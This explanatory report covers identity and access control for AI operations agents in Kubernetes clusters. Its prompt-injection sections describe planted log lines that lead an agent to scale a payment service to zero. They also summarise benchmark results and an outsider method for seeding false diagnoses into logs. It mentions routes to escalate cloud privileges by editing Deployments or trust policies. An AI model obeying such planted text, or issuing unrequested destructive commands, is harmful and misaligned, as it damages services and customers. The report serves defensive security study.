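# Identity and access control for AI agents running in production Kubernetes clusters

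## What is an AI agent to a Kubernetes cluster?

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across a group of machines called a cluster. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a tool and receives the result until it determines that its task is done. Operations teams have begun to give such agents work in their clusters. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lists sorting alerts, reading logs and metrics, proposing and applying fixes, and writing scripts to diagnose faults.

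Identity establishes which agent sent a request and on whose behalf, and access control determines what the cluster then lets that agent read or change. Kubernetes has mechanisms for both, but as Podala Narasimha notes, they were not designed for agents.

### The parts of a cluster

Software in a cluster runs in containers. A container starts from an image, which Kubernetes' *Containers* describes as a ready-to-run package of a program's code, the libraries it needs and default values for its settings. Kubernetes manages containers in groups called pods. The containers in a pod share storage and a network address, though according to Kubernetes' *Pods* the most common kind of pod holds only one container. Each pod runs on a worker machine, which Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* calls a node. The pod stays on that node until it finishes, someone deletes it, or the node runs short of resources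 or fails.

People rarely create pods by hand. They describe what they want in an object such as a Deployment, which might specify five copies of a program from a particular image, and Kubernetes creates the pods to match. If a node running two of the five copies fails, Kubernetes starts replacements on healthy nodes.

A namespace is a named compartment within the cluster, and an organisation with several teams often gives each team its own. Deployments and pods belong to namespaces, but nodes and storage volumes do not (Kubernetes, *Namespaces*), so a permission that covers a single namespace does not extend to the machines its pods run on.

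All of these objects exist as records, and requests to read or change them go through the API server. *The Kubernetes API* describes this server as the core of the control plane, the set of components that manages the cluster. People, the cluster's own parts and outside programs all communicate through it, and a database called etcd stores the recorded state. Other components act on what the records contain. *Kubernetes Components* lists a scheduler, which picks a node for each new pod, and the kubelet, a program on every node that keeps its pods running.

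Most changes to a cluster therefore begin as an edit to a record. For example, setting the number of copies in a service's Deployment to zero shuts the service down, because other components then remove its pods.

### The path of one request

Suppose a program asks the API server to increase the number of copies of a service from five to six. According to *Controlling Access to the Kubernetes API*, the program opens an encrypted connection, and the server presents a certificate so the program can verify the server's identity.

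The server then authenticates the request, which means establishing who or what is making it. It tries its authentication modules in turn until one accepts the sender's credential. If none does, the server rejects the request with status code 401. Otherwise the request carries a username from that point on. For software in a pod, the username belongs to a ServiceAccount, the Kubernetes identity for running programs, and the software proves that identity with a token.

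Authorisation determines whether the username may perform the requested action. The modules at this stage check the username, the action and the object. For example, they check whether this program may update a particular Deployment in a particular namespace. Approval from any one module is enough, and if all of them refuse, the server returns a 403.

The request then reaches admission, where modules can also examine the content of the change, so a rule can treat the number six differently from a zero. Admission modules can modify the request, for example by filling in default values, and any one of them can reject it. If none does, the server checks the request's format a final time before writing it to etcd. Kubernetes auditing can keep a chronological record of the whole sequence.

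Requests that only read data skip admission control, so the API server returns the data once it has authorised the request. No stage checks how the returned text might affect the program that receives it. This is hardly a gap for ordinary software, since a dashboard displays a log line without treating it as an instruction.

### The agent's loop

An agent works from its context, the text the model processes each time it selects a next step. At the start, the context holds standing instructions, the task and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a tool's name and arguments, such as a request for the last hour of a service's logs. The surrounding program runs the tool and appends the result to the context. The model then processes the whole context again to select the next step.

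Podala Narasimha points out that this process is open-ended. The model chooses which tools to call, and with what arguments, during the task rather than following a sequence fixed in advance. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, so text from one incident can affect decisions in a later one.

The return of results into the context is the whole point of the loop. A log full of database timeouts ought to send the agent to look at the database. But any other text in the log enters by the same route, and the model receives it in one sequence with the operator's instructions. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre treats this as a property of the technology: in NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the current defences all try to overlay a distinction between instruction and data on models that inherently lack one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing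 AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's blunter version, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". (A token in this sense is a fragment of text, unrelated to the credential of the same name.)

### Running in a cluster and operating on it

Many agents that run in Kubernetes can do their jobs without permission to change any Kubernetes object. A coding assistant, for example, may only need somewhere to write and run programs. The Kubernetes project's *Running Agents on Kubernetes with Agent Sandbox* (March 2026) describes such workloads as single, isolated instances that keep their state, sit idle for long periods and then run code that is often untrusted. If an attacker takes over one of these agents, the damage depends on what its pod can reach, such as credentials, network destinations and the node's operating system.

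An operations agent also runs in a pod, either in the cluster it manages or in a separate cluster from which it manages others. Its tools, however, act on the managed cluster by querying logs, restarting services, changing how many copies of a service run, or proposing configuration edits. The agent has all the risks of the coding assistant, and it can also change software that belongs to other people.

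An agent's permissions determine whether it can operate on the cluster. The API server lets even a coding assistant do so if its pod happens to hold a credential for editing Deployments.

Clusters had automated operators long before they had AI agents. A controller is a loop that compares an object's desired state with its current state and acts to bring the two together. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares it to a thermostat. For instance, the Job controller watches for new Job objects, which each describe a task to run to completion, and uses the API server to create the pods the task needs. It uses labels to identify its own pods, so it leaves a Deployment's pods alone.

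A buggy controller can do serious damage, but its behaviour follows from code that an engineer can review, and it responds to particular fields of particular objects. A persuasive sentence in a log file has no effect on the Job controller, for example. The code also shows which objects a controller needs to access, so its permissions are fairly easy to scope.

A human operator is much less predictable than that, and reads the same logs and tickets as an agent. But an engineer who found an order to shut down a service in the middle of an error message should wonder who put it there. People also fall for forged messages, so the difference is one of degree. Podala Narasimha claims only that an agent, unlike a human operator, does not *reliably* distinguish instructions from data. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and everything it reads during the task, including logs that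 don't yet exist when a reviewer inspects the prompt.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, to make the model follow an attacker's instruction. The attacker does not need to use the agent or even connect to it.

Logs are well suited to prompt injection. *LogJack* (2026) calls it "trivially easy" to get a string into a log, because an application that fails on a user's input will typically log the error with the input included. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) adds that security logs by nature record what adversaries did, so a system that feeds them to a model lets the attacker write part of the prompt. Leaving out suspicious entries is not much of a remedy, because the malicious text is inside the evidence the model has to analyse.

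The text does not have to look like a command, either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers sent crafted requests that left misleading telemetry (logs, metrics and similar system signals). This telemetry led operations agents to compromise their own clusters.

All this gives the attacker the use of someone else's authority. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider induces it to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the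 compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's command, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have helped much, since the billing file was not the only sensitive one and users had good reasons to name files in other directories. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would then have had to supply the authority along with the name.

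The compiler received the file name through a channel reserved for the user's choice. An agent is in a worse position because its context mixes requests with evidence, which is why the NCSC calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

### The checkout incident

This report uses one incident, based on a walkthrough by Podala Narasimha, to test each control. A service called checkout runs as a Deployment in the namespace prod-payments. When its error rate rises, an alert fires, and an incident-response agent takes the alert as its task. The agent has tools to read logs and metrics, restart a Deployment, and change its number of replicas.

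The agent fetches recent logs. An attacker has placed a line among the errors, instructing any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling checkout to zero. In Podala Narasimha's version, the attacker controls another workload in prod-payments and writes the line from there. According to *LogJack*, typing the line into a form that makes the application fail could be enough.

Models do not always follow such a line, but suppose this one does, and the agent asks the API server to scale checkout to zero copies. The server correctly authenticates the request, because it comes from the agent, and correctly authorises it, because the agent has permission to scale workloads in that namespace. Unless an admission rule restricts the number of copies, the server stores the change, the pods disappear and customers can no longer pay. This happens without a stolen credential, and every check works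 as configured.

### What to assume about the attacker

Podala Narasimha's threat model assumes that once a prompt injection succeeds, the attacker fully controls the agent's choice of tools and arguments ("we grant the attacker the agent"). It does not rely on an estimate of how often injections succeed, and a control counts only if it still holds after one does. The assets to protect include the cluster's workloads and configuration, any credentials or confidential data the agent can reach, the agent's stored memory, and the audit trail that links actions to whoever caused them.

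The threat model covers four ways an adversary can get in, alone or in combination, and one case with no adversary. The right-hand column applies them to checkout.

| Case | What it involves | In the checkout incident |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | The attacker controls some text that the agent will read | The planted log line |
| Malicious tool server | The attacker controls a service that provides the agent's tools, and can change their descriptions or results | A metrics tool returns its readings with a hidden instruction attached |
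| Malicious generated code | Through planted text or a hostile tool, the attacker influences code that the agent writes and runs | A diagnostic script also looks for credentials |
| Low-privilege insider | A permitted user of the agent tries to exceed their own authority | A developer without rights in prod-payments has the agent restart checkout |
| Benign failure | A model error or a feedback loop causes harm | The agent keeps restarting checkout while the fault lies in a database |

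The insider is closest to Hardy's original story, since the developer, like the Tymshare user, has every right to give the deputy work.

Defences designed for the worst case do not depend on which model the agent uses, so a team can replace the model without redoing the security analysis. However, they also restrict an agent that nobody has attacked. Approvals slow down repairs, and closed networks break tools that fetch documentation. Assuming the worst also does not show how likely an attack is to succeed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* is a design study by a single independent researcher and reports no measured attack rates, so its claims about which controls would work are based on analysis.

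Any access control depends on some components being trustworthy. Podala Narasimha trusts the Kubernetes control plane, which includes the API server, along with the identity provider, the policy engines, and the gateway, a proxy that checks calls between the agent and its tools. Each node's kernel and the software that runs its containers are also trusted, but only to the extent that this software isolates workloads from one another. Podala Narasimha does not trust the model, the agent's process, its context, anything it retrieves, any code it generates, or tool descriptions from servers outside an approved registry. This division relies heavily on the gateway and the policy engines, and Podala Narasimha lists vulnerabilities in the policy engines among the remaining risks.

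This scheme fits the case with no attacker less well. A malfunctioning agent can't do anything that a hijacked one couldn't, so limits on the attacker also limit the error. But in the last row of the table, the agent has permission for each restart, and the first may well have been sensible. A rule that checks each request separately would allow every restart, and the incident would get worse. Stopping the loop requires a limit on repetition. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary, but gives no incident counts to support this ranking.

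## Can the model be relied on to refuse planted instructions?

If models reliably ignored text like the planted line in the checkout logs, an agent's permissions would matter much less. In researchers' tests, models followed such text anywhere from never to almost always, depending on the model, the wording and the number of tries the attacker got.

### Commands hidden in cloud logs

*LogJack*, which Harsh Shah published in April 2026, is a benchmark for debugging agents that work on AWS. It consists of 42 log entries, error reports and similar records, which Shah placed in real AWS resources among realistic content. Of these, 32 contain an attack meant to make the agent widen permissions, send data out, change a configuration, create resources or run the attacker's code. The other ten are harmless, though some describe past incidents and list the steps that resolved them.

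Some attacks contain an obvious override marker. Others look like operational advice and cite a made-up runbook (a team's written repair procedure), and still others split the command across several lines.

Shah gave eight models tools for reading the records and for running AWS and shell commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. Each model faced every attack five times under each of three prompts, for 160 trials per prompt. The "active" prompt told the agent it could investigate and fix issues. The "passive" prompt added an instruction to report findings without executing any fixes. The "encouraged" prompt told the agent to execute a fix directly once it identified one.

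The table shows results under the active prompt, except in the passive-prompt column. "Verbatim" means that the first dangerous command in a trial exactly matched the planted command.

| Model | Verbatim | Any dangerous command | Verbatim, passive prompt | Any dangerous command, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
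| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 trials. Shah attributes these to the planted text, and Sonnet's record of no dangerous commands in 50 trials on harmless records supports that explanation. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.6, which issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless records than on attacks. Llama's 44% rate on harmless records suggests that, even without an attacker, the model tends to carry out commands simply because they appear in a log.

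Recognising an attack did not guarantee a safe response. Sonnet flagged the injection in 115 trials and Opus in 128, but both sometimes issued dangerous commands afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a record as suspicious and removed the address the command would have sent data to, but still issued the rest of the command, which changed a production setting. GPT-4o resisted an attack with an obvious marker in all five trials, but followed the planted instructions in all five trials of an attack with a fake procedure number.

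Telling the agent not to execute fixes worked well for every model except Llama. It also eliminated dangerous commands on the harmless records. But the incident-response agent at checkout exists partly to apply fixes, so its operator could use this instruction only while the agent is investigating. The instruction is also just more text in the context, and Llama's 30% result shows that a model can disregard it.

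These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Shah wrote the attacks by hand and identified dangerous commands using unvalidated text patterns. The agents could run any AWS or shell command, whereas a production agent might only have a tool for restarting a Deployment. Shah therefore treats the results as an upper bound on the impact for agents with narrower tools. The differences between models are probably more informative than any single rate.

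### A false diagnosis from an outsider

*LogJack* places the attack in the log in advance. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider could get it there through a public website, with no account on the system and no knowledge of the agent. (AIOps is the industry's term for using AI in IT operations.)

Their automated tool first crawls the application and lists the addresses that accept input. It then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in the form fields, headers and cookies, and requests pages that do not exist. The application logs many of the resulting errors, including the attacker's text. On a demonstration social network, 120 requests produced 29 contaminated records. The burst of errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent, so an attacker could trigger the checkout investigation as well as supply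 the evidence for it.

The planted text offers a plausible cause for the errors and a fix that would leave the system insecure. It doesn't tell the agent to abandon its task. The agent keeps working, and the attacker's fix looks like an easy way to finish. The researchers call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that satisfy a stated goal without achieving its purpose.

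Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on three applications, including an online shop with its own checkout service. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, downgrade a service to a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials, and the attack succeeded in 90% of them. It succeeded in 84% of trials with GPT-4.1 and 96% with GPT-4o.

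A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed fix matched the attacker's, so the 90% measures bad proposals rather than damaged systems. A separate language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 cases they checked by hand. Human reviewers might catch some of the bad proposals, but the agents often added accurate details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which would make it more convincing.

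Whether the attacks succeeded depended on their wording. When the researchers replaced their own text with ten standard injection phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, every attack failed, even in the configuration that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of those trials and mostly ignored it in the rest. A team that tests its agent only with well-known phrases could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

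### Filtering and cleaning the input

Cloud providers sell filters that scan text for prompt injection before a model processes it. In *LogJack*, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source classifier also detected one, but raised a false alarm on a harmless record. Amazon's Bedrock filter does not inspect tool results. The filters detected the same attacks once Shah removed the log formatting, which suggests that timestamps and error codes make an attack look like ordinary operational text.

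Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with their false diagnoses. Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all of them, and DataSentinel, a detector from academic research, caught 15%. The three detectors would provide little protection against this attack, though they would cause little disruption because none flagged any clean input.

AIOpsShield, the researchers' own defence, removes text that outside users can control, whether or not it looks suspicious. Before the agent goes into service, a fuzzer (a program that sends malformed requests to provoke errors) fills the application's inputs with a unique marker string. AIOpsShield then searches the logs, metrics and request traces for the marker to find which fields can carry a user's text, and a language model writes a template for each kind of record. When the agent runs, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with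 neutral labels. For example, a failed login under a username that contains an attack becomes a failed login by "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors.

None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield in place. The test favoured the defence, which found the vulnerable fields with the same crawler and fuzzer that the attack used. An attack could still get through in an input that the crawler misses or in a record without a regular structure.

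AIOpsShield appeared to reduce the agent's usefulness only slightly. Across 12 fault scenarios with three runs each, the agent succeeded 18 times without AIOpsShield and 17 times with it. But the faults were misconfigured network ports and missing database users, which an engineer can diagnose without customers' input. If checkout crashed only on addresses with an unusual character, the agent would need the text that AIOpsShield hides.

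AIOpsShield would help if the attacker typed the planted line into a checkout form, but it would probably not help in Podala Narasimha's version of the incident, where whole log lines come from a workload the attacker controls. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does not cover attackers who can corrupt other sources of the agent's input.

### Results for newer models

The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and their successors do much better on general tests. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the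 time. Schneier (2026) reported corresponding figures of 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

Extra safeguards can further reduce the attack success rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 3.7% success rate for attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser. After Anthropic added a component that scans incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios.

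Sol failed much less often in OpenAI's own tests than in Gray Swan's. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that Sol failed on 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained. However, OpenAI also trains its production models on GPT-Red's attacks, so this figure partly reflects training against the same attacker. The test also used direct injections, whereas the checkout attack arrives indirectly, through data.

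Gray Swan has since begun publishing independent comparisons. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, and open-weight models were generally more vulnerable in Gray Swan's comparisons. This matters for companies that host a model in their own cluster to keep their logs private, since they can't use the closed models that resisted attacks best.

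None of these newer tests used Kubernetes logs. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions. Logs are full of code-like text, so a low attack success rate on emails and web pages may not hold for logs.

### When the attacker can retry

Attackers can often try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

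1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model refuses planted instructions 99.9% of the time, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not fully independent, though. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured rates. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That test may have used different attacks from the later ones, so the table is best read one row at a time.

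| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts in every row. A likely reason is that the single-attempt rate averages over easy and hard targets. Suppose half of all targets are immune and attempts on the other half succeed 0.2% of the time. The average is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen target the probability of success is about 43%, and it can never exceed 50%. The formula also doesn't account for attackers adapting their wording after each failure, which improves their odds.

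In a cluster, each attempt requires the agent to start an investigation and read the planted text. The model processes the lines it reads from a log together, so a thousand planted lines in one log are not a thousand independent attempts. An attacker who could trigger one investigation an hour would need about six weeks for 1,000 attempts, and the operators might well notice. But the attacker could spread the attempts across many companies and would need only one to work.

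Better models lower the risk. According to the formula, an attacker needs about 22 attempts for a 50% chance of success at Sol's rate, and about 350 at Opus 5's. A longer campaign requires more resources and gives defenders more chances to spot it. The improvement need not make the agent less useful. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's training left Sol's capability scores and rate of unnecessary refusals unchanged. Schneier considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

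A lower attack success rate is a good reason to choose a resistant model for the checkout agent, but it doesn't reduce the damage from an attack that succeeds. If the agent has permission to scale checkout to zero, a successful attack can stop customers from paying, whether it took one attempt or 350.

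## How does an agent prove which workload it is?

Kubernetes attaches permissions to identities, so limits on the checkout agent work only if the API server can distinguish its requests from other programs' requests. Software in a pod usually proves its identity with a ServiceAccount token, a signed file that Kubernetes places inside the container. Cloud providers accept these tokens too, and a separate standard, SPIFFE, defines identities that also work outside Kubernetes.

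### From a new pod to a verified request

Every namespace has a ServiceAccount named default, and a pod runs under it unless the pod's author chooses another. Unrelated programs can share an identity this way, so Podala Narasimha recommends a separate ServiceAccount for each agent. Suppose the checkout agent runs in a namespace called agents, under a ServiceAccount called incident-agent.

When someone creates the agent's pod, an admission module adds a directory to it. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the directory contains the token, the namespace's name, and certificate data that lets the agent check that it has reached the real API server. After the scheduler picks a node, the kubelet on that node requests the token from the API server. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* (2019), a kubelet can request tokens only for pods on its own node, so an attacker who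 takes over one node can't use its kubelet to get tokens for pods on other nodes.

The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a standard format that combines a set of claims with a cryptographic signature. If anyone alters a claim, the signature no longer matches. The shortened set of claims below is for the checkout agent and uses the times from an example in Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*.

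```json
{
  "iss": "address of the cluster's token issuer",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:agents:incident-agent",
  "aud": ["address of the API server"],
  "iat": 1700077413,
  "exp": 1731613413,
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "pod": {"name": "incident-agent-x7k2p", "uid": "778a530c..."},
    "warnafter": 1700081020
  }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the issuer, and `sub` is the username that the API server uses for authorisation. The `aud` claim, short for audience, identifies the service that should accept the token. The `iat` and `exp` claims give the issue and expiry times in seconds since the start of 1970.

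The agent's software reads the file and attaches the token to each request. The API server checks the token's signature, expiry time and audience, and looks for a pod with the name and unique ID given in the token. If someone has deleted the pod and created another with the same name, the IDs differ and the request fails. Kubernetes cannot cancel one of these tokens individually, so an operator who no longer trusts a token deletes its pod. The API server starts rejecting the token 60 seconds after the pod's recorded deletion time.

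The audience claim limits what a recipient can do with the token. Older ServiceAccount tokens had no audience, so any service that received one could use it to impersonate the sender elsewhere. Now a pod can hold a separate token for each service it calls, and the API server rejects a token meant for a secrets store. A token with several audiences loses much of this protection, because each recipient can use it with the others.

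A service other than the API server can verify a token by submitting it to the API server, which performs all the checks above, or by downloading the cluster's public keys and checking the signature itself. Checking the signature locally avoids a call to the cluster for each token, but the service can't tell whether the pod still exists, so it would keep accepting a deleted agent's token until the token expired.

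### A one-hour token that lasts a year

A Kubernetes token lasts one hour by default, and a pod can request a lifetime as short as ten minutes. The kubelet replaces the token after 80% of its lifetime, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. It therefore replaces a one-hour token every 48 minutes, and the agent's software has to reload the token file to get the new one.

In the example above, however, `exp` is 31,536,000 seconds after `iat`, exactly one year. Kubernetes made this exception for older client programs, which read the token once at start-up and would have lost access when it expired. When the API server receives a request for a token with the lifetime that automatically mounted tokens use (3,607 seconds in the example), it issues one that works for a year. It records the shorter period in `warnafter` and reports that period to the kubelet, so the kubelet keeps replacing the token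 as normal. If a program uses a token after the `warnafter` time, the API server notes this in its metrics and audit log.

A stolen copy of the checkout agent's token could therefore work for up to a year if the agent's pod survives that long, as it might when the agent runs continuously. If the agent instead gets a new pod for each incident, the token stops working soon after the incident ends.

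The extension is on by default. A configuration check from the security company Tenable recommends turning it off because of the risk from stolen credentials. Administrators should first check the metrics for programs that still use old tokens, which will fail without the extension. The extension applies only to tokens requested with one specific lifetime, so a team can instead avoid it by disabling the automatic token for the agent's pod and requesting one with a different lifetime.

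### Exchanging the token for cloud credentials

The checkout agent may also need access to a cloud account, for example to read metrics stored there. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents exchange their ServiceAccount tokens for short-lived cloud credentials, so nobody has to store a permanent cloud key in the cluster. The provider can then attribute each action to the agent in its audit log.

The exchange usually relies on the cluster's public keys. An administrator registers the cluster as a token issuer with the cloud provider and records which cloud permissions each ServiceAccount can obtain. The pod receives a second token whose audience is the provider. The provider verifies the token's signature, checks the username against the administrator's record, and returns temporary credentials. The details differ between Amazon's EKS, Microsoft's AKS and Google's GKE.

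| Service | What links the ServiceAccount to cloud permissions | How the exchange works |
|---|---|---|
| EKS, IAM Roles for Service Accounts | A trust policy on an AWS role, which names the cluster's issuer and the ServiceAccount | The AWS library in the pod sends the token to AWS's Security Token Service |
| EKS Pod Identity | An association in EKS between a role, a namespace and a ServiceAccount | A helper program on the node sends the token to EKS |
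| AKS, Microsoft Entra Workload ID | A federated credential on an Entra identity, which names the issuer and the ServiceAccount | The Azure library in the pod sends the token to Entra |
| Workload Identity Federation for GKE | A Google Cloud access policy that names the namespace and ServiceAccount | A metadata server on the node exchanges the token with Google |

Anyone who can edit the link between a ServiceAccount and a cloud role controls which workloads can use that role. If the checkout agent can change the trust policy on an AWS role that reads customer records, an attacker who hijacks the agent can add its ServiceAccount to the policy and read those records. The planted commands in *LogJack* included similar attempts to widen cloud permissions.

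An agent can also get around the link from inside the cluster. Suppose the checkout service's ServiceAccount has a cloud role that can read payment data. A Deployment's pod template specifies both the image and the ServiceAccount, so an agent that can edit Deployments in prod-payments could run an attacker's image under the checkout service's ServiceAccount. The cloud provider would then issue that image credentials for the role. The usual way to restart a Deployment is also to edit this template, so an agent with permission to restart checkout may also be able to change its ServiceAccount unless another rule prevents it.

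The cloud record usually identifies a ServiceAccount by namespace and name, which creates a further risk. If someone deletes the ServiceAccount but leaves the record, an agent with permission to create ServiceAccounts could create one with the same name in the same namespace and inherit the deleted account's cloud access.

### Certificates and SPIFFE

ServiceAccount tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds a copy of one can use it. In its announcement of version 1.37, Kubernetes (2026) calls this their one big downside. A program has to send its token to authenticate, so every service it contacts receives a copy and can impersonate the program. Giving the token an expiry time, restricting its audience and binding it to a pod reduce this risk but don't remove it.

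A program can use a certificate to prove its identity without sending a secret. The certificate contains the program's name and public key, signed by an issuing authority, and the program keeps the matching private key. When it connects, the program sends the certificate and uses the private key to sign data from that connection. The other side can verify the signature but can't reuse it to impersonate the program.

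SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for naming workloads and issuing them such credentials. Each name starts with a trust domain, a set of systems that share an issuing authority. The checkout agent's name might be `spiffe://prod.example/agents/incident-agent`, where `prod.example` is the trust domain. An SVID is a signed credential that contains this name. It can be either an X.509 certificate (the kind that websites use) or a JWT.

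SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, issues SVIDs through a central server and a helper program on each node. Before the server will work with a helper, the helper has to prove which machine it runs on, a step called node attestation. In a cloud, this proof can be an identity document that the provider signs for each virtual machine.

Workload attestation then establishes which program on the node is requesting an identity. The checkout agent connects to the helper through a local socket, and the helper gets the agent's process number from the operating system. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), SPIRE can check the process's Unix user, its ServiceAccount and the digest of its container image, a hash that changes whenever the image changes. If these match the properties an administrator registered for incident-agent, the process receives that identity. The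 process needs no password, and another process on the same node can't get the credential simply by asking for it.

The image check can provide more protection than a ServiceAccount token. If an attacker starts a different image under the incident-agent ServiceAccount, the pod still receives a valid token, but it does not receive an SVID if the registration requires the original image's digest. However, someone has to update the registration with every release. The check also depends on the node's operating system, because an attacker who controls it can give the helper false information.

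Two programs with X.509 SVIDs can use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identities. Each sends its certificate, signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, and checks that the name in the other's certificate is one it should communicate with. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent service and a document service authenticate each other this way, using certificates that last one hour and renew automatically. A separate JWT identifies the person the agent is acting for. Someone who steals only that JWT can't open the connection, because doing so requires a certificate and its private key.

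Mutual TLS authenticates only the two ends of a single connection. When the checkout agent calls a gateway and the gateway calls a metrics service, the metrics service receives the gateway's certificate, not the agent's. JWT SVIDs can pass through a gateway, but they are bearer tokens.

### Certificates issued through Kubernetes

Running SPIRE means operating another security-critical system. Kubernetes now has a built-in way to deliver certificates, called Pod Certificates, which became generally available in version 1.37 in August 2026. *KEP-4317*, the design document by the developer ahmedtd, lists the feature as alpha in version 1.34 and beta in 1.35.

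The process resembles the one for tokens. The kubelet generates a private key and requests a certificate on the pod's behalf. If a program called a signer approves the request, it issues the certificate. The kubelet then writes the key and certificate into the container and later renews both.

Kubernetes does not yet include a signer, so a team has to install one or write its own. Tinycert, the example signer in the announcement, can issue SPIFFE certificates but is not a full production solution. The Kubernetes project expects to eventually include a signer for SPIFFE client certificates, which would do the job ServiceAccount tokens do now. Certificates from built-in signers will last at most 24 hours, while those from other signers can last up to 91 days.

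Certificates would protect the checkout agent's identity from a malicious metrics service, or from a proxy that records the credentials it receives. They would do less against an attacker who controls the agent's process. The private key is in a file that the process can read, so the attacker can copy the key or make requests from inside the pod.

### How finely to divide identities

An organisation can give one identity to a whole product, each agent, each agent session, or each task within a session. Narrower identities make the logs more informative and let an operator stop a smaller part of the system at a time, but they require more automation.

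| One identity per | What a log entry can show | What revoking it stops | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Some agent from the product acted | Every agent from the product | One account, with all the permissions that any of the agents needs |
| Agent | The incident-response agent acted | All of that agent's current sessions | One account and set of permissions per agent |
| Session | The instance handling a particular alert acted | One session | Automatic creation and deletion of an identity for each run |
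| Task | The agent acted during a particular step, such as a restart | One task | A new credential for each task, and services that can verify it |

A product-level identity can give an agent access to documents it doesn't need. Red Hat's demonstration runs the same document summariser as summarizer-hr, which has access to personnel documents, and as summarizer-tech, which has access to finance and engineering documents. If the two shared an identity, both would have access to all of these documents. Many organisations don't even give each product its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

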